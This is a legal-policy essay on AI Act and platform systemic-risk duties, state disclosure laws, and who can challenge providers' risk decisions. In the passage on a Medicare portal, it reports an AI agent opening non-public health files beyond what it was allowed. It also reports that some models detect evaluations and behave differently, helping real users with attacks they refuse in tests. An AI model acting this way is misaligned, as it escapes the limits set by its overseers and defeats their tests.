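The most open-ended term in the AI Act is "society as a whole". It is the last item in the Act's list of interests and could cover nearly anything, even though the list looks closed. Palumbo, writing in Technology and Regulation, mentions unemployment and inequality among the long-term effects of AI that might count. A provider could defend its reading of the law whether it treated mass unemployment as a systemic risk or ignored the jobs its model could replace.

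Even the word "systemic" is ambiguous. It could plausibly refer to risks from a large technical system, such as a model that millions of people use, or risks to a social system, such as the labour market or the press. Palumbo thinks the law covers both, but he finds no accepted theory of how digital technology damages social systems.

The choice can affect which harms a provider finds. For example, many employers might use the same model to screen job applications, and it might slightly favour people from wealthy areas. A provider that looks for violations of individual rights may find none that it can prove, while one that looks at the labour market may find that a whole group now has worse prospects.

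Other EU laws also require companies to manage risks, but those laws mostly concern things that are easier to define or measure, such as a bank's capital or a chemical's toxicity. The closest precedent Palumbo finds is a directive that requires developers to assess how building projects affect "cultural heritage", which he takes to mean physical objects such as monuments.

The lack of objective criteria is a less serious problem for biological and cyber risks, where experts can settle much of the assessment. It becomes serious again when the provider decides how much risk to accept, because a court has no set level to compare the decision with.

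### Restrictions on people's rights

Systemic risk duties also allow companies to restrict what other people can do. Under Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limitation on a right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, serve a recognised aim and be proportionate.

Removing illegal posts causes little difficulty here, because the platform is carrying out a decision that a national or EU legislature has already made. But when a platform restricts a lawful post because of a systemic risk, no legislature has decided that this type of speech should be restricted.

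The main objection is that the Digital Services Act itself provides the legal basis. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they have found, using measures that are reasonable, proportionate and chosen with regard for fundamental rights. Palumbo answers that these terms permit more when the risk is greater, and that platforms assess the risk themselves. A platform that considers a risk grave can therefore justify a severe restriction as proportionate.

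For the same reason, the 2022 copyright ruling helps defenders less than it first seems to. The Court let platforms choose how to prevent copyright infringement, but legislators had already defined infringement and stated that the measures must not block lawful uploads.

Platforms had house rules long before the Digital Services Act, just as a café owner can ask a guest to leave. Their power is now "quasi-regulatory", in Palumbo's sense, because they restrict other people's rights in order to fulfil a legal duty. In doing so, they also interpret contested public values, and the Commission can influence the outcome. Their decisions resemble those of legislators and public authorities, although they are private companies.

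### The Commission's influence

The Commission, as a public institution, can correct the companies it supervises, but Palumbo argues that this supervision creates another problem. Article 13(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires each institution to stay within the powers that the Treaties give it, a principle lawyers call institutional balance. If the Commission, the EU's executive, steers companies towards a particular idea of civic discourse or acceptable risk, it makes a choice that belongs to Parliament and the Council.

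The Commission also has considerable discretion in competition law, which it has long enforced across the EU. But in competition cases it can measure prices and market shares, which give courts a firmer basis for review than the state of public debate does.

The Commission can also influence systemic risk management informally. If it wants a provider to accept less risk, it can raise the matter in a meeting. To change the AI Act's computing threshold, however, it has to publish a delegated act and give Parliament and the Council a chance to object. The threshold therefore gets more parliamentary scrutiny than the level of risk the public should bear.

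Closer supervision would not remove this constitutional problem. It would shift discretion from companies to the Commission without giving Parliament or the Council more say. It could still make companies safer or more consistent, but Palumbo warns that mixing public and private decisions can weaken accountability. A user whose post disappears may not know whether to blame the platform or the Commission.

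### How well the argument holds

The Court has never ruled on whether a duty to manage systemic risk transfers political discretion. Palumbo applies principles from cases about scrap metal, short selling and border patrols to a type of law that did not exist when the Court decided them. Meroni also concerned an executive body that delegated its own powers, under a treaty that has since expired. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act remain binding unless the Court declares the relevant parts invalid.

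The Court could also avoid the conflict by reading the duties narrowly. In *The Digital Services Act's red line*, Husovec (2024) argues that the Commission may not invent rules about lawful speech. It can demand that platforms remove or demote specific illegal content, such as war propaganda where a legislature has banned it. Against lawful disinformation, it can demand only measures that do not depend on a post's content, such as a "circuit breaker" that slows the spread of any post that suddenly goes viral.

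Husovec derives this limit from the same principle of legality in Article 52 of the Charter. In his view, even a proportionate restriction is unlawful if the Commission had no power to demand it. A crisis does not change this, because the Act's emergency procedure lets the Commission act faster but gives it no new powers over content. If the Commission could decide which speech is unacceptable, it would also take from member states a power they never gave the EU.

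This reading would remove much of the problem with the Commission, and judges may well prefer it because courts try to interpret EU laws in ways that keep them valid. But in practice it is hard to separate neutral measures from those that depend on content. Husovec counts labelling and fact-checking as neutral, yet a platform has to look at a post's content before it can do either.

His limit also applies only to the Commission. Companies may still ban lawful content in their terms and conditions, provided they follow the Act's rules on those terms. Husovec sees this as part of their freedom to run a business. Palumbo still sees a problem if they do so to meet a legal duty.

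#### Is a duty of care a delegation?

A more basic objection is that the AI Act might not delegate any public power to providers. The bodies in Meroni administered a public scheme that charged other companies. A provider that decides how to train and release its own model uses a freedom it already had. Before the AI Act, it could accept any level of risk that other laws allowed. The Act requires it to assess and mitigate the risk, much as the law of negligence requires a builder to take reasonable care without defining "reasonable" for every building site.

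If this is right, a successful legal challenge could have the strange result of giving providers more discretion. If the Court annulled the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks, providers would still decide whether their models were safe enough to release, but they would no longer have to explain their criteria to the AI Office.

Palumbo's best reply is that the duty reaches beyond the company's own affairs. A builder can take care without deciding which lawful opinions the public may hear. This reply works well for platforms that restrict users' speech to protect civic discourse, but less well for a provider that protects its model against theft or trains it to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent.

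The objection also shows that the constitutional question is narrow. When a company writes a frontier safety framework voluntarily, no legislature has delegated anything to it, so Meroni does not apply, even though the company has more freedom than it would under EU law. A decision can therefore lack democratic legitimacy without breaching the limits on delegation.

#### Platforms and AI models

Palumbo concedes that the argument about rights is stronger for platforms, which directly manage what their users post and see. He says only that a similar situation "cannot be excluded" under the AI Act.

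His main example is access to information. People increasingly use chatbots as they use search engines, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has warned that search engines can violate freedom of expression when they filter or remove results. A chatbot that refused to discuss a disputed election could have a similar effect if enough people relied on it. This concern is less hypothetical now that ChatGPT also falls under the Digital Services Act.

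Only serious interferences require a decision by the legislature, and the exact threshold is unclear. Detention by border guards at sea is far above it. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to culture a dangerous virus probably falls below it for most users, who can find general information elsewhere, but could seriously hinder a researcher who depends on the model. The Court might also give more weight to a policy that affects millions of people than to individual refusals.

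### Who decides what "systemic risk" means

The constitutional case against the AI Act therefore rests more on its undefined terms than on restrictions of rights. Carey supports part of Palumbo's argument here, although his main concern is legal certainty. He argues that the Act delegates the meaning of systemic risk to private actors, because a provider can learn little from the criteria for classifying a model about which harms to prevent. A provider can know that its model exceeds the computing threshold without knowing what the law requires it to do about elections or inequality.

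The Code of Practice fills this gap, and over a thousand interested parties took part in drafting it. The companies whose models create the risks were among them, so they helped define their own obligations. A study of online gambling found that such codes can express an industry's own morality, and Carey worries that this one could too. He also expects providers to favour risks they can measure with technical tools, since they have most of the expertise.

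He cites the Code's third draft, which moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that providers had to assess to a list for "potential consideration". The final version is somewhat stricter. Providers have to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but they decide whether a risk to those rights is systemic. Only four risks are compulsory for every provider to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation.

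Independent experts, not companies, led the drafting of the Code, with contributions from academics and civil society organisations, and the Commission endorsed the result. This makes little difference to Palumbo's argument, however, because neither the experts nor the Commission is the legislature.

Carey identifies a further gap in the AI Act that makes the provider's choices more important. The Act places systemic risk duties on the company that develops a model, while a business that builds the model into a product mostly has transparency duties unless the product counts as high-risk. Yet harm usually occurs through products. If a provider overlooks a danger that appears only when its model runs inside, say, a popular news app, the app's owner may have no duty to look for it. If legislators extended the systemic risk duties to such businesses, however, small companies might struggle to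 meet them.

### What would cure the defect

If Palumbo is right, better procedure alone could not make the current arrangement constitutional. Even if a provider published its reasons, consulted the public and answered every objection, a company would still be making a political choice that belongs to the legislature.

Even very precise criteria would not satisfy Meroni if the provider wrote them, because the objective criteria have to come from the authority that delegates the power. For example, a provider's framework might accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident with more than 1,000 deaths. Outsiders might be able to check whether the provider kept to that limit, but the limit would still have been set by the provider, which receives the power.

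Writing in Technology and Regulation, Palumbo raises a separate question: whether the arrangement respects the rule of law, if legislators may give companies these powers at all. Procedure matters more for this question. The safeguards he names, transparency, contestability and participation, could make arbitrary decisions less likely and show who was responsible for them. He does not say how much of each would be enough, and he calls for research on how companies make these choices in practice.

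Only legislation could fix the defect itself, but legislators would not have to write every detail. For instance, Parliament and the Council could forbid providers to release a model that substantially helps people without specialist training make a pandemic virus. Virologists would still design the tests, and the Commission could update them through delegated acts. For more contested harms, the law would have to settle more questions, such as whether and on what grounds a chatbot may withhold lawful political information to protect an election.

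This would bring back some of the problems that delegation was meant to avoid. Laws take years to pass, and Palumbo acknowledges that they may fail to adapt and that political bias could affect the decisions. A parliamentary majority could define healthy civic discourse to suit its own parties, but voters could remove that majority at the next election, which they cannot do to a provider.

Companies' risk assessments would still be useful to legislators. Husovec sees the Digital Services Act largely as a way to produce evidence. If neutral measures fail against a risk from lawful speech, parliaments can write better rules using what companies and researchers have learned. An AI provider's reports could serve the same purpose, for example by showing which safeguards failed and what useful functions users lost.

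Even if the Court found the duties of AI providers invalid, it could keep them in force until the legislature had decided what they should protect. When it annulled the border rules in 2012, it kept their effects in place until new rules could replace them. The Commission proposed a regulation the following year, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2014.

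## What can outsiders learn from the disclosures companies must make?

Companies' risk reports can help legislators write better rules only if legislators, or the people who advise them, get to read them. Anyone who wants to object to a company's decision has the same need. The association of hospitals in the earlier example would want three kinds of information about the provider whose model can help attackers:

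- **the rules** it follows, meaning its frontier safety framework and the criteria for acceptable risk in it
- **the reasons** why it decided to release this model under those rules
- **the evidence** behind the decision, such as test results, and reports of any incidents after the release.

Laws in the EU, California and New York require companies to disclose some information about how they manage systemic AI risk. But much of it goes only to a public authority, and the public learns least about incidents.

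### The AI Act: a full report for the AI Office, perhaps a summary for the public

Besides the Framework, the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. In the report, the company must justify accepting the remaining risks and name conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also give the results of all relevant tests and explain how it ran and scored them.

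For each test, the company provides at least five random samples of the inputs and the model's outputs. A score of 30% on a hacking test is hard to interpret alone, but the samples can show whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or because the test software had a fault. The company also includes any reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If no outside evaluators tested the model, it has to explain why the Code's exceptions applied.

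The AI Office receives all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The report is normally due by the time the model reaches the market, but if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must explain why the company considers the model safe enough, but it can omit the test results, so the AI Office may be unable to check that explanation for about three weeks.

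A company must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it makes the first judgement about what is necessary. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code does not require it to show where it has done so. It need not publish a summary of the Model Report if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

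Under this necessity test, the only reason to publish is to reduce risk. The public's interest in judging the company does not count, so a provider could conclude that informing the AI Office is enough.

An outsider who asks the AI Office instead will probably learn little. The Code's recitals, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, apply Article 78 of the AI Act to everything companies submit. That article obliges authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests.

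### California and New York: published rules, confidential incidents

California and New York make publication the default for company disclosures. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

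Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, such a developer must publish its framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The company may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, so readers at least know that something is missing, and it must keep the full text for five years.

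When the company releases a new model, it also publishes a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far third parties were involved. The law does not expressly require the company to explain why the remaining risk is worth taking.

A company must justify a material change to its framework, but it has 30 days to publish the change. The wording of this requirement seems to allow it to loosen a threshold, release a model under the new threshold and publish that threshold a few weeks later. An outsider who wanted to know whether commercial pressure had changed the threshold would find out after the release.

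SB 53 also covers fewer harms than the AI Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious acts by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control. The law does not require companies to publish anything about discrimination, elections or unemployment.

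New York copied most of this, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) identifies a few differences. Large developers must tell the state who owns 5% or more of the company, and they have less time to report incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also add publication requirements by regulation, so the public may later see more than the Act guarantees.

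New York and California both exempt incident reports from their freedom of information rules. California does this through SB 53, and New York through the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its final form. Both states also exempt the summaries that large developers submit, usually every three months, about catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Keeping these summaries confidential matters because a company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and the public may not know during that time that the model exists.

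The public will instead get a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Only a handful of companies train such large models. If two of them each had one incident in a year, readers might learn that there were two incidents but not which companies' safeguards had failed.

Members of the public can also report incidents. New York opened a portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The office must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public.

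The table compares who receives what.

| | EU, under the Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The AI Office gets the full Framework, and the public a summary if necessary | The public gets the framework, with redactions |
| Reasons for release | The AI Office gets a full justification | No express duty to justify the release |
| Test results | The AI Office gets details and samples, and the public a high-level description if necessary | The public gets a summary |
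| Incidents | The AI Office and national authorities get a report | A state office gets a report, and the public yearly aggregated information |

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes letting states exchange the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. More officials would then know about a danger, but researchers and the public still could not read the reports.

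### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of this until August and did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

The EU and the two states could not have protected Australia, but the case shows what their rules would achieve if the same thing happened at home. Under the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

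- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have missed the deadline, because even if it had discovered the intrusion on 31 August, it would have had to report it by 5 September. If the intrusion counted only as a breach of rules protecting people's rights, such as those on personal data, OpenAI would have been on time if it had discovered the intrusion in late August.

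California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but the shorter deadline might make no difference here because both states define such incidents narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control over it, counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. Opening files does not injure anyone by itself, so OpenAI might have had nothing to report.

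The only other way an incident can qualify is if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Whether an agent that strays into a health portal meets that description would depend on how it got there and what it concealed.

None of the three laws would have shortened the first delay, since each reporting deadline runs only from when the company learns, or has good reason to believe, that something happened. The Code does more than the state laws to bring incidents to a company's attention. Under it, companies should look for incidents in media and police reports, social media and research, and tell users and other third parties how to report them. But companies' own reports go to authorities, so an organisation whose files a model had opened would have to rely on the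 authority, the company's goodwill or other laws to find out.

### What readers got from platforms' risk reports

AI companies have published documents under these laws for less than a year, which is too short a time to judge how useful the documents are. Platforms have a longer record under the Digital Services Act, which requires them to publish their risk assessments and audit reports. They may remove confidential information and details that could weaken security or harm users, but the Commission receives the full version. The first public versions appeared in the last week of November 2024, more than a year after the first platforms had to complete their assessments.

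Readers soon found the reports hard to compare. In *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, Broughton Micova (2024) noted that each company divided up the risks in its own way. Amazon used four broad categories, while Google used 40 separate risk statements. TikTok reduced public health to medical misinformation, which leaves out, for example, how an app's design affects sleep.

Broughton Micova also looked for evidence on terrorist content. Some platforms reported that they buy moderation help from outside firms or cooperate with each other, but not how much they depend on shared databases of known material. If many platforms rely on one database, a mistake in it spreads to all of them. A report on a single service cannot reveal this weakness if it omits such details. In her view, part of the problem is that companies write the reports to show that they comply, so they present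 themselves as doing their best.

This problem remained in the second round of reports. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compares the first two rounds from social media platforms and finds that even the rating scales differ.

| Platform | Levels of severity | Levels of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No scale | No scale |
| Snapchat | 3 | 3 |
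| Pinterest | 4 | 4 |
| LinkedIn, TikTok, X | 5 | 4 |

A severity of 3 is the highest rating at Snapchat but the middle one at X. The companies also use different criteria to rate severity. For instance, X considers whether the harm can be undone, while TikTok considers which groups it affects.

#### The European Board's first report

The European Board for Digital Services, in which national supervisors work together, must report every year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and the best ways to reduce them. These reports were supposed to give readers an overall picture, but Watolla's main criticism of the first, from 2025, is that it summarises what platforms and civil society organisations wrote without assessing it.

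The chapter on risks follows the Act's four areas in order, without examining which risks are most common or how they vary between member states. The chapter on countermeasures lists them without judging whether they are proportionate or effective. The Board declined to describe these countermeasures as best practices, which the Act asks for, and said that nothing in the report evaluated whether platforms comply.

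The Board's sources are also hard to trace. It lists the platforms' documents in detail but gives no full bibliography for the research it used, and it rarely cites a source for a claim. When it writes that "several" platforms reported risks to public figures, readers cannot find out which ones.

Watolla's objection that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised is less convincing, because the sentence she quotes from the report says that the report does not provide an overview of such risks. The Board may also have had a good reason to be cautious about judging compliance, since a verdict in a general report could prejudge the Commission's investigations. That would not explain why it failed to compare the platforms' methods.

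#### Access to data

Companies' own reports will always leave gaps, and Broughton Micova expected the first round to be most useful for showing researchers which data to ask for. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can study data that is already public on a platform. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national authority can also request internal data to investigate systemic risks.

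Platforms have not always cooperated. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Researchers have therefore needed the Commission to enforce their right to data, and the first fine came more than two years after the duties began.

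The AI Act gives independent researchers no comparable right. Someone who doubts a provider's claim about its model can test the public version, if the provider's terms allow it, but cannot demand the provider's internal test results or its records of how people misuse the model.

### Three questions to ask of a published report

A reader can judge any risk report by asking which harms the company considered, where it set its thresholds and why, and whether an outsider could check the evidence. Judging by Watolla's description, Facebook's 2024 report does fairly well on the first question. Meta, which owns Facebook, covered the four areas in the Act and added a category for deception and fraud.

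Meta rated the risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before countermeasures and tier 2 after them. Hate speech fell from tier 4 to tier 2, and copyright infringement stayed at tier 2. But Meta did not rate probability and severity separately, so readers cannot tell whether it believes that abuse material has become rare on Facebook or that it reaches fewer people before moderators remove it. It is also unclear whether the same tier represents the same amount of harm for copyright infringement as for child sexual abuse material.

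Without those separate ratings, the third question has no good answer either. An outsider could accept or distrust the move from tier 5 to tier 2 but could not recalculate it.

For AI models, the closest equivalent is the system card, in which a company describes a new model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. California and New York accept it in place of a separate transparency report if it contains the required information. A card that met only the legal minimum would cover catastrophic risks and leave out most of the social harms that platforms must consider.

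The reader of a card can compare it with the framework in which the company must already have published its thresholds for unacceptable risk, an advantage that the reader of a platform report lacks. Suppose the framework requires stronger security once a model can plan a cyberattack without help, and the card reports that the new model can do this. If the card does not mention stronger security, the reader has found a possible violation. The reader still may not learn why the company chose that threshold rather than a lower one.

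The evidence is the weakest part of these disclosures. A company must summarise its test results, but it need not publish the questions, the model's answers or the settings it used. Two companies could each report that their model "failed" a test of biological knowledge, even if one model had much more time and help than the other. The AI Office could detect such a difference from the samples it receives under the Code, but the public does not see those samples.

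Companies can disclose more than the law demands, and some disclose far more than others. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere score companies from 0 to 100 on what they reveal about their models, from training data to effects on users. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney both scored 14.

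The researchers had added new indicators and companies, so the fall in scores does not prove that any one company became more secretive. It does suggest that public scoring has not produced steady progress. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous model.

### Evidence that disclosure cannot fix

Full publication would help less if the tests misled people. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque because someone keeps them secret from systems that are opaque because their overseers cannot reliably evaluate them. An example of the first kind is COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company that makes it treats the method as a trade secret, but any trained statistician could assess the method if the company had to disclose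 it.

Frontier models are harder to assess because some can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A model might refuse to help with an attack during an evaluation and then help a real customer. The published result would be accurate but misleading about the risk. Rost argues that access to a model's internal parameters and training records does not solve this problem.

He claims more broadly that disclosure works less well as systems become more capable than their overseers. He bases this on six cases that he rated alone, and he acknowledges that these cases cannot separate the effect of capability from that of weak institutions. The most capable models in his sample are also the ones that companies govern through voluntary commitments. Better institutions might therefore achieve more than his ratings suggest.

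The problem is also a reason to disclose different information, such as how testers checked whether the model detected that it was being tested. Incident reports also become more valuable, because they record what a model did outside testing. But all three laws keep these reports from the public.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how a filter recognises questions about nerve agents would help people get around it. Test questions about dangerous viruses can contain dangerous knowledge. Publishing them can also spoil the test, since they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory.

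Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information when public safety is at stake, but they still deserve some protection. If a company had to reveal how it trained its model, competitors, including those with worse safeguards, could copy its work. Confidentiality may also encourage companies to report incidents frankly. The Code supports frank reporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

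These reasons for secrecy apply much more to evidence than to a provider's rules and the reasoning behind them. An attacker learns little from the fact that a provider accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major accident, or that it weighed this chance against faster drug development. The public has its strongest claim to share in these value judgements. A provider might fear criticism or lawsuits if it published them, but facing these is part of being accountable and doesn't endanger anyone's safety.

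A company also has an interest in calling embarrassing information sensitive, so it should not make the final decision on what to withhold. California's duty to explain redactions helps a little, because a regulator can later compare the explanation with the full text. The Code goes further by giving the AI Office the unredacted report. In both cases, outsiders cannot find out whether a particular redaction was necessary unless an authority checks it for them.

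### Information and the power to use it

Disclosure changes a company's behaviour only if someone can act on what they learn. Rost draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, for whom accountability means that an outside body can see what someone has done, demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost finds all three in the US regulation of medical devices. The regulator publishes summaries of its decisions, expert committees question the evidence, and the regulator can order a recall or withdraw a device from the market.

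In the early platform reports, for example, auditors found that LinkedIn told users too little about decisions on content they had reported and made it too hard to complain. LinkedIn promised to fix both problems by early 2025. Readers of the public report could have noticed the same faults, but the company had no duty to respond to those readers.

Besides reading companies' disclosures, the European Commission can now demand information, gain access to models and have them recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). How well it can use these powers depends partly on the staff of its AI Office. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter called for the Office's safety unit to have 100 people. They praised the existing staff but warned that urgent deadlines left nobody to follow developments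 at the frontier. If the staff have no time to study a Model Report, they will learn little from it, even if it contains hundreds of test results.

New York and California can hold a company to its own published framework. This improves on voluntary policies, which a company can break without legal consequences. But a company that openly adopts a lax threshold, follows it and reports its results honestly has still complied with the law. The threat of fines may even encourage companies to promise less, although New York tries to prevent this by requiring them to describe their procedures "in detail".

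The fines are also small. New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company at that level, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it would be far less. These developers may worry more about publicity and about scrutiny from the AI enforcement unit that, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's attorney general announced on 17 November 2026.

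The attorney general decides whether to bring a case under the RAISE Act. Pozza and colleagues point out that the Act gives private parties no right to sue. If the association of hospitals compared a provider's framework with its system card and found a broken promise, it could inform the state but could not sue the provider under the Act.

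## Who can challenge a company's risk decision?

Under New York's law, the association of hospitals can report a broken promise but must leave any further action to the attorney general. The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom gives people a reason to want more than this. He holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if that someone is kind. A slave with a gentle master, for example, still depends on the master's mood. In Pettit's view, power is acceptable only when something forces its holders to track the interests of the people under it.

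Elections give citizens some control over government, but a majority can overlook a minority's interests, and most decisions never come up in a campaign. Pettit therefore compares citizens to authors when they elect a government and to editors when they challenge particular decisions through courts, ombudsmen and similar institutions. For such challenges to work, decision-makers have to give reasons that people can dispute, people need a way to object, and somebody who can change the decision has to hear them. Someone who loses after a fair hearing has no grounds for complaint about the system.

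Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, extend Pettit's idea from states to AI companies. Customers can leave a company much more easily than citizens can leave a state, but leaving doesn't protect them from a systemic risk. If a chatbot helps to elect a government, for example, people who have never used a chatbot still have to live under that government.

### Why individual appeals do not fit diffuse risks

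Suppose a provider blocks a customer's account for breaking its rules on political content. The customer knows about the decision, has most of the evidence in her own messages, and wants her account back. A reviewer can settle the matter quickly, and the result affects hardly anyone else.

A threshold for acceptable risk differs in each of these respects. It doesn't single anyone out, and the provider holds the evidence. The harm may never occur, or nobody may be able to trace it to the model. If the provider changes the threshold, the product changes for all its customers.

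Individual losses may also be too small to justify a lawsuit. If a manipulated election cost each of five million voters €20, the total loss would be €100 million, but no voter would go to court over €20. Class actions are meant to solve this problem, but Cohen and Suzor explain that they often fail because claimants need a recognised legal claim and proof of who caused the harm, which is difficult when the threat is new. Some countries also require a concrete injury, so nobody there can sue to prevent one.

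Courts may also insist on assessing each person's damage separately. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim against Google for this reason. The claim was brought on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent.

### What a public challenge needs

Cohen and Suzor name three conditions for public contestability. People must be able to organise, power must be divided, and the public needs information from sources besides the company. The disclosure laws in the EU, California and New York only partly meet the last condition.

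Organising lets people pool money and expertise, and helps them notice that they share a problem. Exposing a system's errors can take a lot of pressure. The errors in the Australian government's "robodebt" scheme, which used automated calculations to demand repayments from welfare recipients, came to light through complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, several Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission.

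Dividing power means that several bodies inside and outside a company can check each other and none dominates the rest. OpenAI tried a simpler design, in which a non-profit board with a public-interest mission controlled the business. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors objected, staff threatened to resign, and he soon returned. Cohen and Suzor point out that the board's decision looked arbitrary because it had not given clear and persuasive reasons. They think a body that can simply remove or veto another has little incentive to explain itself.

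They do not want everyone to be able to challenge every decision, and they suggest objective criteria to exclude objectors who act in bad faith. They also warn that making it easier to sue achieves little by itself, because courts can enforce only the limits on AI that a law or some other rule sets. Under the AI Act, providers write many of these limits themselves.

### An objection to an election threshold

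Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every provider following the Code of Practice must assess. Suppose such a provider measures how often a conversation with its new model changes a test participant's choice of political party. Under its framework, the risk is unacceptable at 10% or more. The result is 5%, so the provider releases the model and publishes a summary.

A civil-society group that monitors elections reads the summary and thinks the 10% threshold is far too lax. If a million voters discussed an election with the model and 5% of them changed their vote, that would be 50,000 votes, which could decide a close election. The provider might answer that people pay less attention to a chatbot at home than in an experiment, and that the changes would partly cancel out unless the model favoured one side. Both positions are reasonable. The group wants the provider to defend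 the threshold to someone who can change it.

A small election monitor can start by writing to the provider, but the provider has no duty under the AI Act or the Code to reply. Cohen and Suzor found that technology companies mostly deal with public interest groups informally, and that outsiders often need personal contacts or a scandal to get a response. Campaigners against Facebook's and Instagram's rules on female nudity used petitions, virtual sit-ins, street protests and celebrities, and won only small changes. Companies also listen more to groups that represent a large share of their revenue, which the monitor does not.

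#### The AI Office

Any person or organisation can complain to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but only about AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot. The tool excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers. A group could use it if a chatbot under the AI Office's direct supervision broke the Act's ban on harmful manipulation, but not to object to the risk threshold under which the provider released the underlying model.

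Only businesses that build AI systems on someone else's model can use the channel for complaints about Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The group could look for such a business, perhaps the maker of a voter information app, but the business would have to complain under its own name about a supplier it depends on. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the supplier can see the complaint when it exercises its rights of defence, and the Commission keeps the personal data in the complaint for ten years after closing the file.

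The group might also qualify as a downstream provider by building a small voter information chatbot on the model and offering it to the public. The Act defines a downstream provider as the provider of an AI system that integrates a model, with no minimum size. The Commission might still reject the complaint as contrived, since complainants have to explain why they qualify.

Even a downstream provider has far fewer rights than the company it accuses. The table compares their rights under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs proceedings that can lead to a fine.

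| | Accused provider | Downstream provider that complained | Civil-society group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to comment | At least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages | Before the Commission closes proceedings that followed its complaint | None |
| Access to the file | Yes, with protection for other parties' secrets | None | None |

The accused provider needs strong rights because it faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine does not justify denying the people exposed to the AI risk a hearing.

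The case may also never reach formal proceedings. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it clarifies questions with the provider. For companies that have signed the Code, the Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow it. A provider that has justified its 10% threshold in the required form may therefore face little challenge from the AI Office.

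The group can still send the AI Office an ordinary letter. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone who writes to an EU institution to an answer, although a simple acknowledgement would meet that requirement. If the Office handles the letter badly, the group can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but cannot overrule the Commission.

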